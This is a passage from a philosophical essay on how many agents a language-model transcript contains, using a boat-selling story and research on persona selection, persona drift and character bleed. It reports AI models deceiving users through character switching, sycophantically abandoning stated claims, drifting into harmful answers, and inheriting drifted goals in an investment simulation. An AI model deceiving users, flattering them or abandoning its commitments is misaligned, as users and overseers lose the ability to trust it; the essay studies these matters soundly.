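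Marks and colleagues leave the question open. On their persona selection model, post-training selects and refines one of the many characters that a model can simulate. They don't know how much of an AI assistant's behaviour this explains, and they describe a range of views. The last column of this table gives our own reading of what each view would mean for counting agents.

| View | What lies behind the Assistant | Anything more to count? |
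|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | An agent with alien goals of its own, which could drop the Assistant altogether | Yes |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which character to portray | Doubtful |
| Operating system | A simulation engine with no goals | No |
| Actor | Another human-like character, who is playing the Assistant | Yes, if the actor's own aims show |
| Author | A human-like character who is writing a story about the Assistant | Yes, if the author's aims show |
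| Narrative | A story that is heading somewhere, with no human-like author | Doubtful |

They divide actors into faithful and unfaithful ones. A faithful actor may have private goals but sets them aside while in character, so we can predict the performance from the character alone. An unfaithful actor playing Hamlet might have him argue that actors should be paid more. We would need the actor's goals to explain that speech, since nothing in Hamlet's situation would lead us to expect it.

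The router, which switches between characters, is harder to classify. In one of their examples, a model can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to portray an Alice who lies, or it might portray Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob doesn't know the results and Alice isn't answering, so users are deceived although neither character deceives them. We could attribute a desire for secrecy to the router, but "use Bob for questions about the Olympics" is at least as short a description, so the router looks more like a thermostat than an agent.

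The best evidence that there is something behind the Assistant comes from an experiment with a coin toss. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message that asked for one of two tasks, depending on how a coin landed. Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water as harmfully as possible. They cut the message off just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The Assistant would much prefer the dice task, but here the model was writing the user's words. In many variations of the test, the model leaned towards the result the Assistant would like, whereas the version without post-training usually gave heads and tails about the same probability.

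The model itself may have acquired preferences like the Assistant's. It may have learned to write stories in which things generally go as the Assistant would wish, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment settles which explanation is right, but we hardly need to know that to count agents. If an agent behind the Assistant has the same preferences as the Assistant, listing them a second time won't help us predict anything. The case for a second agent would be much stronger if the coin regularly landed on a task that the Assistant disliked.

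Some evidence also comes from inside models. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes work by Gilg and colleagues, who identified internal activity that indicates how much a model "likes" a task. When the model is portraying the default Assistant, this activity is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, which tricks people into giving away passwords. When the model is portraying an "evil" character, it becomes strong for phishing. If a hidden actor had steady tastes of its own, we might have hoped to find them here, but the activity changes with the character. A hidden actor's preferences could still be recorded somewhere else.

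In the boat transcript, the text outside the user's turns seems to serve only aims that we can attribute to the Assistant, Ana or Ben. We therefore don't need to add the model to the count, although a transcript with an unfaithful actor could give us a reason to.

### The conversation as one agent

The model may be the wrong unit to count as an agent. Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He rules out the model because it is an abstract mathematical object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently across conversations for one coherent description. The hardware isn't the right unit either, because conversations move between machines, as Birch observed, and one machine may handle many conversations at once.

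Congdon quotes Chalmers's alternative, the thread. When one running copy of a model handles a step of a conversation and another copy uses the history of that step to handle the next, the second copy is the successor of the first. A thread is a series of steps linked in this way. The successor relation works roughly like memory, so a thread can continue across different machines and even different models.

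Beckmann and Butlin list five requirements that Chalmers sets for whatever we are talking to. It must process what we type and produce the replies, and it must last through the conversation. Its apparent beliefs and desires must be coherent, and they must be the ones we attribute to it when we theorise about it. Finally, it must be a single unified system.

Goldstein and Lederman reach a similar position from interpretationism in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*. As Beckmann and Butlin explain it, Goldstein and Lederman look for whatever we can predict by attributing a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires to it, without dividing the system too finely. The model as a whole fails this test, but a single instance passes because it tends to be helpful, honest and harmless, and pursues goals the prompt gives it. In a comment on a Substack post by pauldfr, Goldstein says each conversation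 with a model is roughly its own agent. He worries that much talk about personas and role-play comes from a misguided attempt to find one set of beliefs and desires for the whole model.

When a service switches models partway through a conversation, Beckmann and Butlin would count the agent as ending sooner than Chalmers would. As a model processes a text, it stores intermediate results, which can include plans, and reuses them to produce later words. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," a representation of "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line, which ended with "starving rabbit." If a different model took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive those words but not the stored plan, and might finish with "grew into a lifelong habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation with two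 models probably hosts two minds, one after the other. Someone who counts by prediction alone would ask whether the switch changed what the Assistant seemed to want, which is unlikely if only a planned rhyme was lost but possible if the first model had been keeping a secret.

Congdon would divide the thread further. He expects that a reply would still make sense if two different models took turns producing single tokens, and he suggests that threads, if they exist at all, exist only at the level of individual tokens. This may be a fair description of the computation, but it doesn't help predict a conversation, because an agent that lasts for one token can't ask how long a scene should be and then use the answer.

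None of these proposals was designed for fiction. Goldstein and Lederman's account of the agent's desires suggests a way to apply "one agent per conversation" to the boat transcript. On this reading, the user's prompt gives the agent the goal of writing a quarrel, and the cracked hull is part of what it is writing about. This seems better than requiring a single set of beliefs and desires to fit everything the model writes, because the agent would then believe that the hull is both cracked and sound, and would want both to sell the boat and to keep it. An agent with the goal of writing a quarrel would also want to know how long it should be, so the conversation's agent and the Assistant appear to be the same candidate in this transcript. We can then ask whether that candidate plays Ana and Ben as Roberta plays the Queen.

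### The Assistant as storyteller

Keeling and Street do not apply the players' argument to a story that an AI assistant writes, so what follows is an inference from their work.

One model of the boat transcript posits four minds: the user, the Assistant, Ana and Ben. A rival model posits two, the user and an Assistant with detailed beliefs about a brother and sister it is writing about. The two models predict the quarrel equally well. But if the user asks for a packing list after the last line of the scene, the Assistant will provide one. We wouldn't expect that from either sibling's beliefs or desires, which don't explain the question about length either.

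The siblings also seem to meet our condition for nesting. Suppose the user interrupts to say that Ben should be a retired surveyor. From the next line on, he is one, and we can expect him to examine the hull as a surveyor would. He changed because the Assistant's belief about him changed, not because of anything that happened in the boatyard.

Keeling and Street hold that the Assistant is itself a character, produced by a model that has no mind. The same model produces Ana. So one could object that the model is portraying both characters side by side, rather than that one character is imagining the other.

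As far as we can tell, influence runs mainly in one direction. The Assistant's aims affect how the siblings behave. If the user says that the scene is for a school play, Ben will probably stop swearing, although he doesn't know he is in a play. But Ana's aims don't affect the Assistant. It doesn't recommend a broker to the user, and when it asks about length it shows no sign of wanting to get rid of a boat. If the siblings' aims started to appear in the Assistant's own remarks, or the siblings began to share its manners, we would have to ask how far one pattern had spread into another.

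Some experiments support the idea that an Assistant remains underneath a role. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Berczi and Kim in which an assistant playing the Harry Potter villain Voldemort still refuses harmful requests. When the researchers induce the character more deeply, it no longer refuses. Sturgeon and colleagues had models play historical figures such as Charles Darwin, and found that convincing performances left the models' internal representations of what is true largely intact. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that roles are shallow and sit on top of deeper characters such as the Assistant. The models in the experiments they describe played single figures, so we can't be sure that two quarrelling siblings would be equally shallow.

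This also helps with Congdon's objection. When a user tells a model to act as a villain, its apparent beliefs and desires reverse at once, which makes him doubt that they were worth calling beliefs and desires. He wonders whether there is a new interlocutor or one strange entity trying on mask after mask. If the villain is nested, much of the reversal is only apparent, because the Assistant has kept its own values and gained a belief about what the user wants to read. We can test this by having the user break off to ask for help with a real problem. A nested villain should disappear, and the user should get a helpful answer. If the villain stays and deliberately gives bad advice, the Assistant was not merely playing it.

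Ana is still a pattern even though she is nested in another one, and our reasons for positing her still hold. But we should list her separately from the agents who aren't part of anyone else's performance. In this transcript, those are the user and the Assistant, with Ana and Ben nested in the Assistant. Reporting simply that there are four agents would wrongly treat Ana and Ben as independent of the Assistant.

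If the user had taken over Ben's lines, the transcript would be closer to the original game. Ben would be nested in the user and Ana in the Assistant, and either player could surprise the other.

### A story with no Assistant

A developer can remove the Assistant by giving a story's opening to a model that has had no post-training. Marks and colleagues did this with the story of Linda and David, the former coworkers who want the same job, so no assistant agreed to write it or asked how long it should be. This leaves the question of who is playing David if the model isn't an agent either.

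Dennett described something very similar before such models existed. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* (1992), he imagines a novel-writing machine that produces what appears to be the autobiography of someone called Gilbert. The machine's designers did not invent Gilbert and may be surprised by what happens to him. The machine created this fictional self, but Dennett stipulates that the machine is not conscious and has no self.

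If Dennett is right that this is possible, the players' argument can't be used against Gilbert. That argument depends on replacing the characters' minds with the players' minds, and Gilbert has no player. We can predict what he will do next from his beliefs and desires, and we have no author's beliefs and desires to use instead. The same seems to hold for David, whose pattern is not nested in anyone else's unless we can find an author in the text.

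The same two pages about Ana and Ben would therefore contain nested patterns if they appeared in a chat with an Assistant, and free-standing ones if they came from a model without post-training. Calling Ana free-standing means only that nothing else in the transcript explains her behaviour, not that her beliefs are richer or her desires stronger. The two transcripts also differ in content, because only the chat contains a request, a question about length and an answer.

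Dennett then imagines the machine as a robot whose story follows what happens to it. If someone hits the robot with a baseball bat, the story soon has somebody hitting Gilbert with one. When someone locks the robot in a closet, it calls for help, and we have to wonder whom we would be helping. Dennett thinks human selves are similar, in that our brains produce a life story and the self is its main character, a useful fiction like a centre of gravity.

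The philosopher J. David Velleman accepts much of this picture in *The Self as Narrator* (2005), but he denies that such a self has to be fictional. He argues that a robot able to fit its story to its behaviour could also do the reverse. Once it had said it would do something, it would tend to do it, partly to make what it had said true. Gilbert's account of himself would then help to control the robot, so Gilbert would really be in charge, even though the robot had invented him. Velleman thinks that people invent themselves in the same sense, and really are the characters they invent.

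We can apply Velleman's idea to the Assistant and to Ana, although he was writing about people. If the Assistant says it will keep the scene to two pages, that statement becomes part of the text the model continues and makes a two-page scene more likely. An assistant with access to tools may also say it will search a folder and then search it, which changes things outside the text. If Ana says she will phone the broker in the morning, this too makes the call more likely to appear later, but she depends on a narrator to report that morning came and the phone worked. So the Assistant fits Velleman's description better than Ana does, and an assistant with tools fits it best.

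Linda and David's story may still have the kind of implicit author that Marks and colleagues mention, one that a reader would infer from the text. This author need not be a person, and it isn't the model, just as Gilbert isn't the machine. We should count an implicit author, like any other agent, if attributing aims to it helps us predict the story. It has little opportunity to show any aims in a few lines about a lukewarm reference, but it would have many in a novel with a long-delayed revelation.

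### Author, narrator and character

In a story, the author decides what happens, the narrator tells it, and the characters live through it, and their beliefs can all differ. Marks and colleagues give the example of a character who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may have tried to write a sensible character and made a mistake. The digits may also be a coded message to readers, in which case the line has little to do with the character. Only the first explanation gives the character a belief that the author doesn't share.

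It is hard to decide whether the narrator of the boat scene is a separate agent. The narrator describes the boat as if it were real, while the Assistant, if asked, would say there is no boat. A single rule, to speak from inside the story while telling it, explains this apparently large difference in beliefs. Once we know that the Assistant is following this rule and wants to tell the story well, a separate list of beliefs and desires for the narrator improves our predictions very little. It seems better to treat this narrator as the Assistant's storytelling voice and not to count it.

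An unreliable narrator counts as a pattern of his own, nested in the Assistant, while the third-person narrator does not. Suppose a night watchman at the boatyard tells the story in the first person. He insists that he was nowhere near the boat during the storm, but he mentions which plank the crack runs under before anyone has lifted the floorboards, and he changes the subject whenever someone brings up that night. His wish to hide what he did predicts what he leaves out. The Assistant has him mention the plank because it wants the reader to see through him. Their goals are opposed, and we need both to explain the slip.

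*Free indirect speech* makes it harder to tell whose belief a sentence expresses. In this style, a narrator gives a character's thoughts in the third person without adding "he thought". For example:

> Ben walked round the boat. She was sound, thank God, and good for another ten summers.

These sentences have no quotation marks, so anyone sorting the text by its punctuation would assign them to the narrator. The narrator would then believe that the hull is sound, despite having told us on the first page that it is cracked. If we assign the second sentence to Ben, it fits everything else he believes, and the narrator stays consistent. "Thank God" also suggests Ben, because he is the one who would be relieved. So we should divide the text by which beliefs and desires fit each stretch, and use the punctuation only as a first guess.

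Quotations can also contain other quotations. On the second page, Ana might tell Ben, "The broker rang. He said, 'My buyer says he'll walk away if you two dither.'" We can write out the layers with brackets, where each name contains whatever that agent is portraying or reporting:

Assistant [ Ana [ broker [ buyer ] ], Ben ]

The buyer in this sentence appears to want a quick decision, but Ana also wants Ben to decide quickly, and she may have embellished the story or made up the phone call. If she made it up, the broker and the buyer in her sentence are nested in her, and her wish to hurry Ben best predicts what they will "say" next. If the broker later comes to the yard and says he never had a buyer, this second broker can contradict Ana's account of him, and he is nested in the Assistant but not in Ana. The brackets in the first version then show only who was reporting whom.

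The user's side of the transcript needs the same care. A user might paste in an email from a real brother who doesn't want to sell his boat. The email reaches us inside the user's message, but the user didn't imagine the brother, and changing the user's beliefs about him wouldn't change what he wrote. If the email is long enough for the brother's beliefs and desires to help us predict it, we should list him as a separate agent. If the user made up the email to test the Assistant, the brother is nested in the user. We may not be able to tell from the text alone who wrote the email.

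### Lines that separate the readings

We can't tell from most lines in a story whether its characters are nested. When Ana steers Ben away from the pump, we can say that she wants to hide the crack, or that the Assistant is portraying someone who wants to hide it. The line is equally probable under both descriptions, so more evasions like it wouldn't settle the question. We have to look for places where the two descriptions make different predictions.

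Interruptions are often the most useful evidence. Suppose the user interrupts Ana mid-sentence to ask, "Sorry, can we set this in winter?" In the next line there is ice on the ropes, and Ana and her brother Ben behave as though it had always been there. If they were independent of the Assistant, we would expect at least one of them to be startled. Their calm is easy to explain if they believe whatever the Assistant takes to be true in the story.

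A question out of character is almost as good, especially if its timing makes sense only from outside the story. The Assistant asked about length partway through the quarrel, when neither sibling had any reason to stop talking. But the question mostly shows that the Assistant has its own aims. To show that the siblings are nested in it, we also need to see the answer affect them. If the user says "one page" and Ben promptly gives in after holding out for an hour, the page limit probably explains his change of heart better than anything Ana said.

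Some events in a story serve the plot but none of the characters' goals. Suppose Ana is about to tell Ben about the crack when a wrong number interrupts her. Ana didn't want to be interrupted, Ben didn't know she had anything to tell him, and the caller was trying to order a taxi. One such call could be a coincidence, but if it happens whenever she is about to confess, someone other than these three seems to be keeping the secret.

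We can use invented figures to estimate how much evidence this provides. Suppose a phone would ring at any given moment with a probability of 1 in 50 without an author's help, but an author who wanted to delay the confession would make it ring 1 time in 4 when Ana was about to speak. Each well-timed call is then 12.5 times as likely with the author as without, so assuming an author shortens the description of each call by about 3.6 bits. At one bit per letter, stating the author's aim as "keep the crack secret until the end" takes 29 bits, and eight calls would be needed to offset them. But anyone who has read a few novels knows that authors delay revelations. If delaying a revelation were one of 16 devices that the sender and receiver had agreed on, naming it would take only 4 bits, and two calls would be enough.

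Even then, we may have found a convention rather than an author. The rule that confessions get interrupted in stories like this predicts the phone calls just as well as somebody's desire for suspense does. This is the difficulty with what Marks and colleagues call narrative agency, where a story heads in a certain direction without a human-like author whose psychology we could study. Their example is an assistant that starts out helpful and becomes corrupt because it is in the kind of story where that happens, although the assistant never planned it and perhaps nobody else did either.

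We can tell a desire from a convention by putting an obstacle in its way. The user could move the scene to 1850, when nobody in the boatyard has a phone. If the phone calls came only from a habit of inserting them, they would stop, and Ana would confess. An author who wanted the secret kept would find another way to keep it, and might have a rope snap or the harbour master come down the steps. A more general convention could also explain this, so one new interruption isn't conclusive. But suppose the user then asks for the next page to reveal the crack to Ben, and the Assistant suggests waiting because the scene will be stronger if he finds it himself. That is an argument about the story from someone who cares how it turns out, and neither Ana nor Ben could have made it.

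## Does a character that changes during a conversation become a second one?

If Mr Doyle's notes became friendly at Easter, he may have changed his mind, or a new clerk may have taken over his desk. The same two explanations are possible when an Assistant is careful at the start of a long conversation and reckless at the end. Researchers call a change in a character's dispositions during a conversation persona drift. They have mostly studied whether chat products stay safe and useful, so we can learn from their results how much characters change and why, but not how many characters there are.

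### The Assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for drift inside models. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers called activations, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers examined where that point lies when the model portrays different characters.

They used three models whose workings anyone can inspect: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five instructions for each, and put the same 240 questions to the model under every instruction. That gave 1,200 answers per role. They discarded the answers in which the model had not taken on the role, averaged the activations for the rest, and did the same for the model answering as itself. The direction along which the roles differed most had bards and ghosts towards one end and reviewers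 and consultants towards the other. The default Assistant lay almost at the consultants' extreme. They then defined the axis by a subtraction:

Assistant axis = average activations as the default Assistant − average activations over the fully played roles

A model's position on the axis is how far its activations lie in this direction. This position affects what the model writes. When the researchers told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it wrote that it was Qwen. When they pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it wrote that it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

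Lu and colleagues next had other models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end during coding and writing, but moved well away from it when the user worked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own awareness. In one such conversation, Qwen's replies went from hedging about whether it was conscious to telling the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

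The further a model's first reply lay from the Assistant end, the more often it gave a harmful answer to the next question, though the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Angels and demons lay about equally far out, but demons gave more harmful answers. So we can tell from the distance that the model has left its default character, but not which character it is portraying instead. Ana's lines presumably lie some way out too, although the Assistant is still present to ask about length.

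The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on what the user has just said and much less on its previous position. They did not test frontier models or real users, so the finding may not hold for them.

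### Does drift build up?

Earlier work suggested that it does. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Li and colleagues that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. Their explanation, also given in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), was that a model gives its original instructions less weight as the conversation grows.

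Characters that a user or developer assigns seem to fade. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually lost the characters' knowledge and style, and lost more when the user asked for recipes and travel plans than when the user interviewed the character. Their personality test scores shifted from the character's towards those of the same model with no character assigned. This drift may lower the count of agents, because a nested character fades and leaves the Assistant that was playing it.

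The Assistant itself behaves differently after a real working session. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 such sessions, mostly programming. They copied a session at a chosen point, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. When asked for its favourite programming language after the filler, one model said it had no preferences, but after the real session it chose Python.

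Another model scored the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). When Ding and colleagues used one long session as the history, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower than after the filler. Across all 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. A history from somebody else's session had about the same effect, so the model's particular experiences can't have mattered much. A reminder of about 78 tokens reversed the change in nearly every model. Models also still gave assistant-like answers when asked what they were. The size of the effect is uncertain because the scores from five families of judge models differed even in the effect's average direction.

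If the Assistant admits to liking Python but is still fixing the same bug for the same user, we have little reason to think there is a second character. We likewise count someone as one person even though their manner changes at work and changes back at home.

### A break in forty replies

Suppose the Assistant is helping a user rewire a boat, and it adds a caution, such as a reminder to disconnect the battery, in 18 of its first 20 replies but only 2 of its last 20. Half of the 40 replies contain a caution, so describing them by one steady disposition takes 42.7 bits, as it did when we gave Ana and Ben a single disposition.

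We can also describe the replies in two phases. The replies then take 18.8 bits and the two proportions take 4.3. We must also state where the break falls. It could come after any of the first 39 replies, so this takes log₂ 39 = 5.3 bits, and the total is

18.8 + 4.3 + 5.3 = 28.4 bits

The saving of 14.3 bits amounts to odds of about 20,000 to one in favour of a break over a steady disposition. Something almost certainly changed around the twentieth reply, but a second agent is only one possible explanation.

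For example, just before the twenty-first reply, the user may have mentioned spending thirty years as a marine electrician. An Assistant that wants its user to be safe will give many cautions to someone it takes for a beginner and few to an electrician. One desire and one corrected belief then explain all forty replies. This description is also a little shorter, because we no longer have to pick the break from 39 places. If the conversation contains four pieces of news that could have changed the Assistant's mind, picking one takes 2 bits and the total falls to 25.1 bits.

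The user could test this by saying that a nephew who has never held a soldering iron will be wiring the last cabin. The Assistant's warnings should come back if it has only learned something about the user, but they won't if it has stopped caring whether anyone gets a shock.

The totals don't even show that the change was sudden. The number of cautions in each successive group of ten replies might be 9, 9, 1 and 1, which looks sudden, or 10, 8, 2 and 0, which looks more gradual. With so few replies, we could hardly tell the two patterns apart.

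### Four changes that look alike

The Assistant might have dropped its cautions for reasons unrelated to the user's trade. If the user kept complaining about the cautions, the Assistant's goal may have changed gradually until it cared more about pleasing the user than about safety. Another character may have replaced it abruptly because of a software fault, either accidental or deliberately induced by the user. Or the user may have asked it to talk like a gruff old boatbuilder, in which case it should return to normal when the user no longer wants the role-play.

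The following table gives the signs we would look for. The arrangement is ours, and no study has tested it as a whole.

| What happened | Memory of earlier turns | Reason for the change | What reverses it | Old commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Assistant revised a belief | It treats them as its own | News that arrived just before | Correcting the news | Still hold, given the new facts |
| Its goal changed gradually | It treats them as its own | Many small ones, or none | A reminder, or slow change back | Weaken one at a time |
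| Another character replaced it | The record may survive, but as someone else's | None that the old character would accept | Restoring whatever held the old character in place | Lapse at once |
| It played a role and returned | It remembers both the role and what came before | The user asked for a performance | Ending the performance | Still hold beneath the role |

Memory is less useful than we might expect. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, describes a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, which once answered its user's greeting by speaking of Paul as somebody else. The software sent the instructions describing Paul only at the start of a session, so on later turns the model received the full record of the conversation without them. When Fraile Navarro reproduced this fault and had the software run automated status checks, 37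 of 40 sessions went wrong in some way, compared with none of 20 when the software sent the instructions every time.

Some agents returned to normal conversation when the user contradicted them. Fraile Navarro asked 18 of these agents, "who am I talking to right now?" One answered as Paul, and the other 17 answered as Claude, although Paul's whole history was in their context. Among agents that had kept their instructions, all 17 answered as Paul.

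But a new name alone does not make a second pattern. If "Claude" knows about the user's appointments and still wants to keep them, the old list of beliefs and desires continues to predict what it does. The agents that did not recover are stronger cases for a second pattern. One of them treated even the user's correction as part of a conversation with Paul that was "not for me". Paul's wish to help his user predicts nothing about such an agent, so it seems reasonable to count it separately for as long as it lasts.

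Restoring the instructions at the moment of the user's message brought Paul back in all ten sessions where Fraile Navarro tried it. A replaced character can therefore return, just as an Assistant can return from a role, so reversibility alone won't distinguish the two cases. But Paul could not have ended his own absence the way an Assistant should be able to end a role. When the user says "that's enough of the boatbuilder", the Assistant should understand the request, drop the voice and be able to discuss the performance as something it did.

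We can learn more from the reasons a character gives, provided we check whether they could have produced the change. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions after debating moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model. When the other model set out to persuade it, appeals to empathy changed almost as many positions (65.7%) as appeals to information (72.7%). This suggests that new facts were not the main cause of the changes, which makes it less likely that they reflect commendable open-mindedness. In tests with GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, the models' stated beliefs changed early, while their behavior kept changing as the conversation got longer. A transcript that stops in between may therefore show a single character, partway through a change, whose words and actions don't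 match.

In an example from *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), an assistant says that the evidence supports a claim, then says "there are debates" after the user hints at disagreement, though nobody has produced new evidence. A steady wish to agree with the user would explain both remarks, so the change is poor evidence for a second agent, but it isn't a belief revised on evidence either. We often can't tell from measurements of drift which kind of change has occurred. *SPASM* (2026), for instance, describes asking a simulated client "What motivates you at this stage of your life?" at intervals and calculating how far each answer is from the first. A large distance could mean that the client has learned something, lost interest in its old aims or become somebody else.

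A character's old commitments are probably the best guide, because they show in its actions. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to run a simulated investment fund for maximum profit, then sent messages pressing them to care about emissions. All the models except the older GPT-4o-mini almost always kept pursuing profit over 30 steps. But when models took over a fund after GPT-4o-mini had drifted, several continued in the same direction.

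In a variation, the instructions put emissions first for 32 steps and profit afterwards. Most of the models that replaced GPT-4o-mini ten steps into the profit phase recognised the new goal and put new money into profitable shares. But they kept the fund's existing green shares, although they were instructed to use the whole budget. If we follow the fund's manager as one character through the change of model, this looks like a manager halfway through changing course. A newcomer with no ties to the old policy would have had no reason to keep the shares.

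Menon and colleagues also replaced the goal of profit with its opposite after 15 steps, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. It would still be a mistake to count a second agent, because the same desire to follow instructions can explain the behavior before and after the switch. Likewise, a broker who buys different shares when his client changes her mind is still acting on his wish to follow her instructions.

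The boatbuilder is similar, except that the Assistant keeps more of its old aims while it plays him. He may boast that he has never switched off a battery in his life, but if the user smells burning and needs real help, the Assistant should drop the character, as it should with a nested villain.

A character can also return only in part. Lu and colleagues describe a conversation in which the user's first message induced a character willing to help with wrongdoing. After several ordinary requests for explanations, the model's position moved back into the Assistant's range. In half of the runs, it then refused the next harmful request, so at least one of the Assistant's old commitments again guided its behavior in those runs.

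### Connectedness and continuity

Philosophers have long faced a similar problem about people. In their reply to Birch, Keeling and Street took psychological continuity to consist of overlapping chains of causal links, as Parfit does. Parfit calls the direct links psychological connectedness. Ana on page nine can therefore be continuous with Ana on page one without being connected to her.

A link need not be a memory. Keeling and Street mention a childhood fear of heights that someone has forgotten but that still makes them avoid ledges. An Assistant may likewise avoid repeating a joke that fell flat an hour ago without mentioning it.

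They hold that gradual persona drift is compatible with continuity, even if the character ends up substantially different. We wouldn't expect the description that best predicted a child's behaviour to best predict the adult's. They are more doubtful about continuity when a user induces a sudden, radical change. A new character may then have replaced the old one, they say, much as brain damage can abruptly change someone's personality. They leave open whether any surviving links would be enough for continuity.

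This seems broadly right, but the cause of a change matters more than its speed. When Ben finds the crack, he may go from praising the boat to wanting rid of it within a line. This sudden change still depends on what he wanted before, since a man who had never cared whether the boat was sound would have shrugged. A slow change might lack such an explanation. If Ana's aims changed a little on every page for no reason in the story, she would only be drifting.

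We can test continuity on an extreme case. Suppose the boat story grows to eleven chapters, and we can describe Ana in each chapter by ten beliefs and desires. Between each chapter and the next, a new belief or desire replaces one of the original ten. For example, she finds a buyer, loses interest in the money, or takes up gardening. Neighbouring chapters share nine of the ten, chapters one and six share five, and chapters one and eleven share none. Suppose also that by chapter eleven she has forgotten everything that happened in chapter one.

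On Keeling and Street's view, she is presumably still the same character, because the chain never breaks. Goal consistency requires one stable set of desires, so it seems to require dividing her somewhere. But wherever we divided her, she would be almost the same in the chapters on either side.

Of three ways to describe Ana, treating her as one changing character also takes the fewest entries. One list of ten attitudes, updated ten times, takes 20 entries, while a separate list for every chapter takes 110. Two fixed lists, one for the early chapters and one for the late ones, also take 20, but even the best pair gets 15 of the 110 attitudes wrong, and adding those as exceptions brings the total to 35. We should therefore relax goal consistency enough to let desires change as well as beliefs.

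If all ten attitudes had changed between chapters five and six, one list with ten updates would take 20 entries, the same as two separate lists, so we could not use the number of entries to choose between one Ana and two. We would have to ask whether the old Ana helps to explain the new one. Suppose she discovers that the broker has been cheating her, and this accounts for seven of the ten changes. Then a revised Ana is the shorter description. If nothing accounts for any of the changes, and she no longer recognises her brother, we should probably count two.

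In the slow version, Ana is still one character even though her beginning and end have nothing in common, which may seem hard to accept. Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. As *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) puts his view, continuity and connectedness matter whether or not they add up to identity. We can therefore count one character in a transcript and still say that its beginning and end are unconnected.

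Whether a character's early and late stages are connected can matter more to a user than how many characters we count. Suppose the user rewiring the boat had said in the first message that a child would be sleeping on board, and the Assistant had promised to keep that in mind. Three hundred messages later, after many small, reasonable changes, the Assistant recommends leaving a live cable under the bunk. We may be right to count one Assistant throughout, but the user can't rely on its promise any more than if a different character had replaced it.

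## How should characters that leak into one another be counted?

A character can also change by picking up something that belongs to another character. Suppose that on the second page, before any character has mentioned the hull's condition, Ben says, "We'd never get that crack past a surveyor." Ana saw the crack and kept quiet. The narrator told the reader about it, but Ben can't hear the narrator. The model calculated Ben's line from the whole text so far, including the narrator's remarks, and so the line contains a fact that only Ana knew.

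Bleed happens when one character's knowledge, voice or goals pass into another without a reason in the story. Ben's remark about the surveyor is a knowledge leak. Ana's voice would leak into Ben's if he normally swore and rambled about the weather, then started using her short sentences and ending them with her "and that's that". A goal would leak if he asked for the broker's number and argued for selling this week, although nobody had given him a reason to change his mind.

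### What a leak does to the count

The surveyor line makes Ana and Ben slightly less separable, because her list of beliefs and desires now helps us predict something he says. But it is only one line out of, say, twenty, and in the next one Ben proposes a sail on Saturday as if the boat were sound. We can keep his old list and mark the surveyor line as an exception, which takes log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits to identify the line. Merging the two lists would take many more bits, because we would have to explain why somebody who knows that the hull is cracked keeps trying to take the boat out.

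If Ben treats the hull as cracked in every line from then on, we should add the crack to his list. By interpretationist standards he now believes it, even though he has no grounds to. The effect on the count depends on whether the siblings differ in other ways. If Ana wants to sell the boat and Ben wants to keep it, their opposed goals still make them two patterns. But in the version where both want the best price and only Ana knew about the crack, the leak removes the only difference between them, so a second list adds no predictive power from that line on.

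A goal leak works in much the same way. If Ben starts wanting to sell but still thinks the hull is sound, he is still distinct from Ana because his information differs from hers. A goal that comes and goes for no reason is a worse problem, because Ben then fails the test of goal consistency. If this happens often enough, the count falls from two to one because nothing predicts Ben any more, not because he has become Ana.

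A voice leak changes neither list, so it doesn't affect the count as long as the text names its speakers. Without names, voice may be our only way of telling who is talking. The arithmetic is then the same as for turn-taking in the forty unmarked lines. Two dispositions still give the shorter description if a reader who goes by voice misattributes two lines, but if Ben sounds like Ana in two more lines and the reader misattributes four, they no longer do, and we count one agent fewer.

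### Ben under the window

Now suppose that half a page earlier, Ana told the broker about the crack over the phone while Ben was coiling rope under the open office window. The surveyor line is unchanged, but it is no longer bleed, because Ben learned about the crack by overhearing her. The siblings are as separable as they were before.

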